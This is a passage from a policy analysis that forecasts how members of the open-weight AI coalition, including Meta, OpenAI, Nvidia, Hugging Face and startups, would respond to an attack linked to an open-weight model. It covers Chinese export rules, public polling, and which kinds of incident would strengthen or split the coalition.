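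Alibaba went further and launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Because so many people build on Qwen, the decision could affect more developers than any rule passed in Washington in 2026.

The changes followed signals from Beijing. In October China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Under the draft, the government could also restrict the overseas use of language models that it considers "world-leading". Charles Li of TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. A government would write much the same rule whether it was worried about safety or wanted to keep its best hacking tools for itself.

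Alibaba's decision to stop publishing the weights of one important model was a withdrawal. It was not a defection, because Alibaba never joined the coalition and isn't known to have endorsed any limit on what others publish. Withdrawal often has a commercial motive too. Meta switched to a closed flagship months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the House chairmen wrote that Chinese developers had begun a "monetization phase". Tencent and Moonshot did not withdraw, because they still released their models, but with fewer dangerous abilities.

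Even if those abilities are removed, others may be able to restore them by fine-tuning the models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, said leaving offensive material out of training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method could eliminate the risk.

Even so, the Chinese changes weaken one of the coalition's main arguments, that American limits are useless because China will publish its models anyway. If Beijing adopts its draft, it will partly control the supply of strong Chinese weights and could negotiate over them. American startups might lose their best free models even if Washington does nothing.

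### The case that has not happened

None of these incidents was a mass-harm event that investigators traced to an American open-weight model, so they don't show how Meta, Nvidia or Microsoft would react to one. In each case, members could blame OpenAI's security, slow software repairs or China instead of their own releases, so they gave up very little by staying loyal to the coalition.

The public record also probably understates what people do with open weights. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned the accounts. CBS News explained that Anthropic found the misuse partly because its models are closed. A developer of open-weight models would probably not have noticed. TeamT5's researchers could not always tell which model the hackers they studied had used, and CrowdStrike never identified Vapor Panda's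 second model. An attack would put real pressure on an American developer only if investigators could identify the developer's model as the cause, and this will often be harder when the weights are public.

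## Which members would defect after an incident caused by an open-weight model?

If investigators traced a mass-harm event to an American open-weight model, most of the coalition's large companies would probably accept some legal limit on publishing the strongest weights. Hugging Face and the startups that build on open models would probably keep opposing one. This forecast is based on what members earn, their statements and their past behavior, and it is untested because no such event has happened yet.

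In this section, an incident is an attack that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, the scale SB 1047 used, and that investigators publicly link to a particular open-weight model. A member defects if it had opposed laws that make developers test their most capable models and let a government block publication of those that fail, but publicly accepts such a law within six months of the incident. A member that only stops publishing its own weights counts as withdrawing, not defecting.

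Signatories of the July 2026 letter could support a limit after an incident without contradicting the letter. They opposed "premature restrictions" and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and a company could say that the incident met that standard.

### Who has least to lose?

A member is more likely to defect if it earns little from open weights, if investigators could trace the harm to it, if it could do well under limits on releasing them, and if it has changed its position before or said what would change its mind.

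| Group | Needs open weights for its income? | Could investigators trace harm to it? | Could it prosper under the limit? | Changed course, or named a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Yes, through its own models | Yes | Both |
| OpenAI and Google | No | Yes, but their strongest models are closed | Yes, and their closed models would face less free competition | OpenAI has delayed open releases |
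| Microsoft, Amazon and IBM | Partly, through cloud computing and services | Yes, as developers or hosts | Yes | Microsoft and IBM signed the EU code |
| Nvidia | Partly, through chip sales | Yes, through its Nemotron models | Yes | No clear condition |
| Hugging Face | Mostly | Yes, as a host | With difficulty | Has blocked a single model |
| Startups using open models | Often, to keep costs down | Seldom | With difficulty | They switch models easily |
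| Investors | Partly | No | Yes, through their shares in closed developers | a16z welcomed parts of SB 53 |
| EleutherAI and Mozilla | Little | Unlikely | Yes, if it spares smaller models | Mozilla first sought amendments to SB 1047 |

A case from outside AI shows how these factors can combine. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods found that it had legally sold him a shotgun, though not the weapon he used. It stopped selling assault-style rifles, and its chief executive asked Congress to ban them. Dick's earned most of its money from other goods, and it had suspended sales of such rifles once before, after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012. The rifles' manufacturers did not join the call for a ban. One retailer is weak evidence about AI companies, but Meta is the coalition member that most resembles Dick's.

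### Meta's changes of course

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a positive AI future. That year he also said on a podcast that publishing a model might not be safe if AI's abilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. Meta then hired a new research team and began to favour models that it could keep private and charge for, according to Griffin and Wagner in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. Meta released the first of these, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

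Meta returned to open weights on August 10, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The second release took about nine weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses about 42 billion at a time.

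Meta closed its flagship model when it wanted something to sell, not in response to an incident. It returned to open releases a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, which Zuckerberg used as an argument for openness. In July, while Muse Spark was still private, Meta signed the letter defending everyone's right to publish. So Meta's release policy changes quickly, but its position on the law has been much steadier.

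Zuckerberg's August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, is the best guide to what might change that position. He argues that AI is safest when many people hold it. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks and expects widely available models to make most systems more secure. But a lawyer argues against one opponent at a time, whereas an attacker can search thousands of slow-moving organisations for one that has not installed a security fix.

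Zuckerberg is less confident about biological and chemical risks. He wants to approach them "with additional humility" because there are few precedents, and he wrote that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge, then we should adjust our strategy". No other coalition leader is known to have come so close to naming a condition for changing strategy. But he did not say how much harm would justify a change, or whether it would mean keeping weights private, supporting a law or something milder. His preferred remedies are tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments.

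Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This lets Meta stop publishing without him having to say he was wrong. The directors may not restrain him much, because he controls the company, as he says in the essay.

His proposals for cooperating with the government would not let it block a release. Developers would give officials early versions of new models during training, so that engineers could repair critical systems before release. But he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He also wants companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. Meta cannot do that for a model running on someone else's computer, or for the private mode he promises in the same essay, which Meta could not look into.

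Meta is now more exposed than it was in July. Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, so a government could not stop its misuse just by sending orders to data centres. Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the risks specific to open weights, and reported that the model met the company's thresholds for release. After an attack, investigators would want to know how the model had performed in tests with that training removed.

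Meta would probably stop publishing its strongest weights soon after an incident involving one of its models. Whether it would also accept a law depends on the kind of harm. Zuckerberg would probably respond to a cyberattack by arguing that defenders need better open models, but his own past statements would make it harder for him to oppose a law after a biological or chemical attack.

### Companies that also sell closed models

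OpenAI and Google would lose very little from a limit on open weights. Google publishes its Gemma models alongside the closed Gemini, and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss alongside the models behind ChatGPT. The limit would hit rivals' free models hardest. OpenAI has also been cautious about releasing weights before. It held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and postponed gpt-oss for further safety tests in 2025. Sam Altman warned that year that nobody can pull weights back once they are out, according to NDTV. Both companies joined the coalition on only one letter, so their departure would matter less than Meta's.

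Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers on which customers run all kinds of models, and both are large investors in closed developers, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Amazon released its first open-weight model in early December 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, said there that open models might bring work to a company's cloud service and hardware, but that lasting revenue from them was uncertain. Companies seldom fight a popular law over uncertain revenue, so Microsoft and Amazon could accept the limit. IBM could accept it even more easily, because its Granite models are small and a rule for the most capable models would probably not cover them.

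### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open-weight and closed models, so it could accept the limit. Its position probably depends more on the White House than on any incident. President Trump lobbied for Jensen Huang's return as chief executive in November, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), though Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on December 1, partly about how advanced American chips had reached China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, plans public hearings once his party takes control of Congress in January.

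Nvidia needs the government's permission to export its best chips, and that permission is worth far more to it than any free model. It therefore has strong reasons to support open weights while the administration does, and equally strong reasons to agree to limits if the administration asked for them after an attack. Huang said in his prepared remarks (*'I take full responsibility'*) that policies on China and open models "involve real risks and difficult trade-offs". This is polite language from a witness in trouble, and the July letter had already conceded as much. AMD and Intel would also sell chips whatever the law says, and would probably say as little as possible.

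Hugging Face depends on other people publishing models, and it is the host investigators would visit first. Tom's Hardware notes that anyone willing to rent enough computing can download from the site a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without its safeguards. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive forum. The company would probably remove a model linked to an attack within days, along with any copies it could recognise, but still oppose a new law.

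Removing the model's files might not protect Hugging Face from blame. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to such an attack. If all three were blamed, each company could point to someone else's mistake and would feel less pressure to change sides. Nvidia would find it harder than most to shift blame once it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, because it would be both a developer and a distributor.

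### Startups and investors

Startups that build on open models have no closed product to fall back on, so they would probably oppose limits on open weights even after a terrible attack. Many would quietly stop using the model involved, but that would not be defection, because they could still oppose the limits. Startups that publish models have more choice. Mistral, for example, already keeps some models closed and has signed the EU's code of practice.

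The investors could make a deal. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in developers of both closed and open models, welcomed SB 53's provisions for startups, and wants a federal law that would override state ones. After an incident, it might accept federal tests for the largest models in return for an exemption for startups and an end to California's and New York's rules. This is a guess, since the firm has never publicly offered such a deal. But an incident would make Congress more willing to pass a law, and the firm would want to influence its contents.

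### Open-source groups and academics

The open-source groups have little money at stake, so they wouldn't follow a company that changed its position. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about the importance of open-source AI. People like Lane would go on defending open weights if Meta left. The open-source groups might still accept a narrow rule. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face first asked for changes to SB 1047, not its defeat. EleutherAI's researchers have also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on filtering dangerous biology out of training data, so they already take that risk seriously.

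Among the academics, Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors come closest to saying what would change their minds, because their marginal-risk test implies it. An attack, however dramatic, would not meet that test if the attackers could have bought the same help from a closed developer. If an attack did meet it, they could support a limit on models of that kind without abandoning their earlier position.

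Nathan Lambert has said he worries about public infrastructure going down, which is a more concrete threshold than most advocates have given. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun are not known to have given one. Ng would probably see even a severe misuse of open weights as another harmful use for lawmakers to regulate.

### The Democrats who opposed SB 1047

Politicians could change sides faster than companies, and some have already taken positions that would justify it. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047 but supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety", and an incident would be evidence of such risks. She was then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and parties often choose their most senior member as chair, so her view may soon matter more than any company's. Ro Khanna, who also opposed the bill, is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China and could lead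 it if Democrats keep the committee in January.

Their later record offers little evidence. In May 2025 the opponents of SB 1047 who were still in the House voted against a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Every other Democrat who voted also opposed it, mostly because of taxes and health care, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on AI. It does show that Lofgren's earlier wish to leave AI regulation to Congress did not commit her to a bill that would have blocked state enforcement. Gavin Newsom has moved further, from vetoing SB 1047 to signing SB 53, but his term as governor ends in January.

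### Three kinds of incident

After harm caused by a closed model, the coalition would probably stay together, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face. The government could also respond directly with an export order like the one against Anthropic in June, which Khawam describes. The danger to the coalition would come later, if Congress made the administration's voluntary safety tests compulsory for closed models. Those tests leave out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times, so OpenAI and Google would have good reason to ask why a free rival with similar abilities should be exempt.

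Harm from a **Chinese open-weight model** would divide members that publish American weights from members that use Chinese ones. Officials would probably bar Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure, as two House committee chairmen already want. Most large signatories of the July letter could accept this quietly. That would be hard to call defection, because they never publicly defended Chinese models. Meta is an exception. Zuckerberg wrote in August that restricting access to foreign open models would not be "an effective solution", because it would leave people with worse AI and concentrate control of it, even though Meta competes with those models. He also defended distillation, which helps any developer that is behind, including Meta.

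A limit on Chinese models would hurt some companies much more than others. In the latest week UA.News reported, Chinese developers' models handled 73% of the text on OpenRouter and American models handled 19%. But the Lowy Institute found that American models accounted for over 90% of visits to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. Most consumers would hardly notice a ban, but most startups that use OpenRouter would have to change suppliers. As Amazon, Meta and Nvidia release better open models, switching will get cheaper, and the coalition's resistance to a ban on Chinese weights will probably weaken.

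Harm from an American open-weight model would test the coalition most. The table gives members' most likely moves. "High" means a chance of roughly four in five or better, "medium" about two in three, and "low" only a little better than even. These probabilities are based on judgement.

| Member | Likely move within six months | Confidence | Sign that the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 | Support a federal testing law that covers open weights | High | Lofgren and Khanna oppose such a bill, or ask only for more study |
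| OpenAI and Google | Accept tests that can block a release | High | They sign a new joint letter against such tests |
| Meta, after any incident with its own model | Stops publishing its strongest weights | High | It publishes its next flagship on the same terms |
| Meta, after a biological or chemical attack | Also accepts a testing law | Low | It blames access to materials and opposes the law |
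| Microsoft, Amazon and IBM | Accept tests for the most capable models | Medium | They campaign against a law that spares smaller models |
| Nvidia | Takes the White House's side, whichever that is | Medium | It publicly opposes a limit that the president supports |
| Hugging Face | Removes the model but opposes the law | High | It endorses a ban on publishing some weights |
| a16z | Trades federal tests for a startup exemption and an end to state rules | Low | It rejects a bill that offers both |
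| Startups using open models | Keep opposing limits | High | Y Combinator or the Little Tech Association endorses one |
| Mozilla and EleutherAI | Ask for a narrower law | Medium | They endorse the law unchanged, or reject any limit |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues | Support a limit if the attack depended on open weights | Medium | They oppose one even then |
| Ng and LeCun | Keep opposing limits | Medium | Either supports blocking a release |

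If these forecasts are right, the coalition would lose much of its money and political access before it lost its most committed members. The remaining startups, researchers and nonprofits would still argue sincerely for open weights, but with much less influence over lawmakers. But several of the forecasts depend on one another. If the White House defended open weights after the attack, Nvidia would stay, and Microsoft and Amazon would have less reason to leave.

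All of these defections would also depend on investigators naming the model. If investigators could not say which model an attacker had used, companies could wait for the anger to pass. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg proposed giving the government a way into encrypted messages, but dropped the idea within weeks. Technology companies opposed it, and there was little evidence that the hijackers had relied on encryption.

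### What the public would want

Pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general, so their results bear only indirectly on open weights. *The AI Safety Majority*, an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, made people choose between pairs of policies. They preferred required safeguards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules and chose the wording, and a forced choice hides people who have no opinion, but the margins are large.

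A politician reading those numbers after an attack would probably propose mandatory safeguards. Such a requirement could stop publication of the most dangerous models entirely, because no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. Since it sounds moderate, voters who rejected a ban might not realise that it comes close to one for these models.

In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that more Americans worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI harming people on its own. Open weights make such misuse harder to prevent. Most of the 2,051 adults surveyed also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is the coalition's favourite argument. An attack using a Chinese model would strengthen both the fear of misuse and the wish to outpace China, but after an attack using an American model the two would conflict.

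### Could an incident strengthen the case for open weights?

An incident could also strengthen the coalition's support for open weights. The break-in at Hugging Face already has, because members treated the company's use of open models to analyse the attack as proof that defenders need weights they can run themselves. A much larger attack could have the same effect. If hackers disabled hospitals with a closed or stolen model and the hospitals' engineers recovered with an open one, lawmakers would find it very hard to restrict open models. Even an attack with an American open-weight model might lead some members to ask for more openness, since the attacker would keep the weights whatever Congress did and defenders would want a model at least as good.

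This argument works best for cyberattacks, where engineers can use a model to find and fix the flaws that an attacker would exploit. It is weak for biological weapons, because a hospital can't stop an epidemic by downloading a model. It would also be weaker if closed developers had already given hospitals and security firms versions that do not refuse defensive work. The clearest sign that an incident had helped the coalition would be government funding for open defensive models within a few months, with no new power to block their release.
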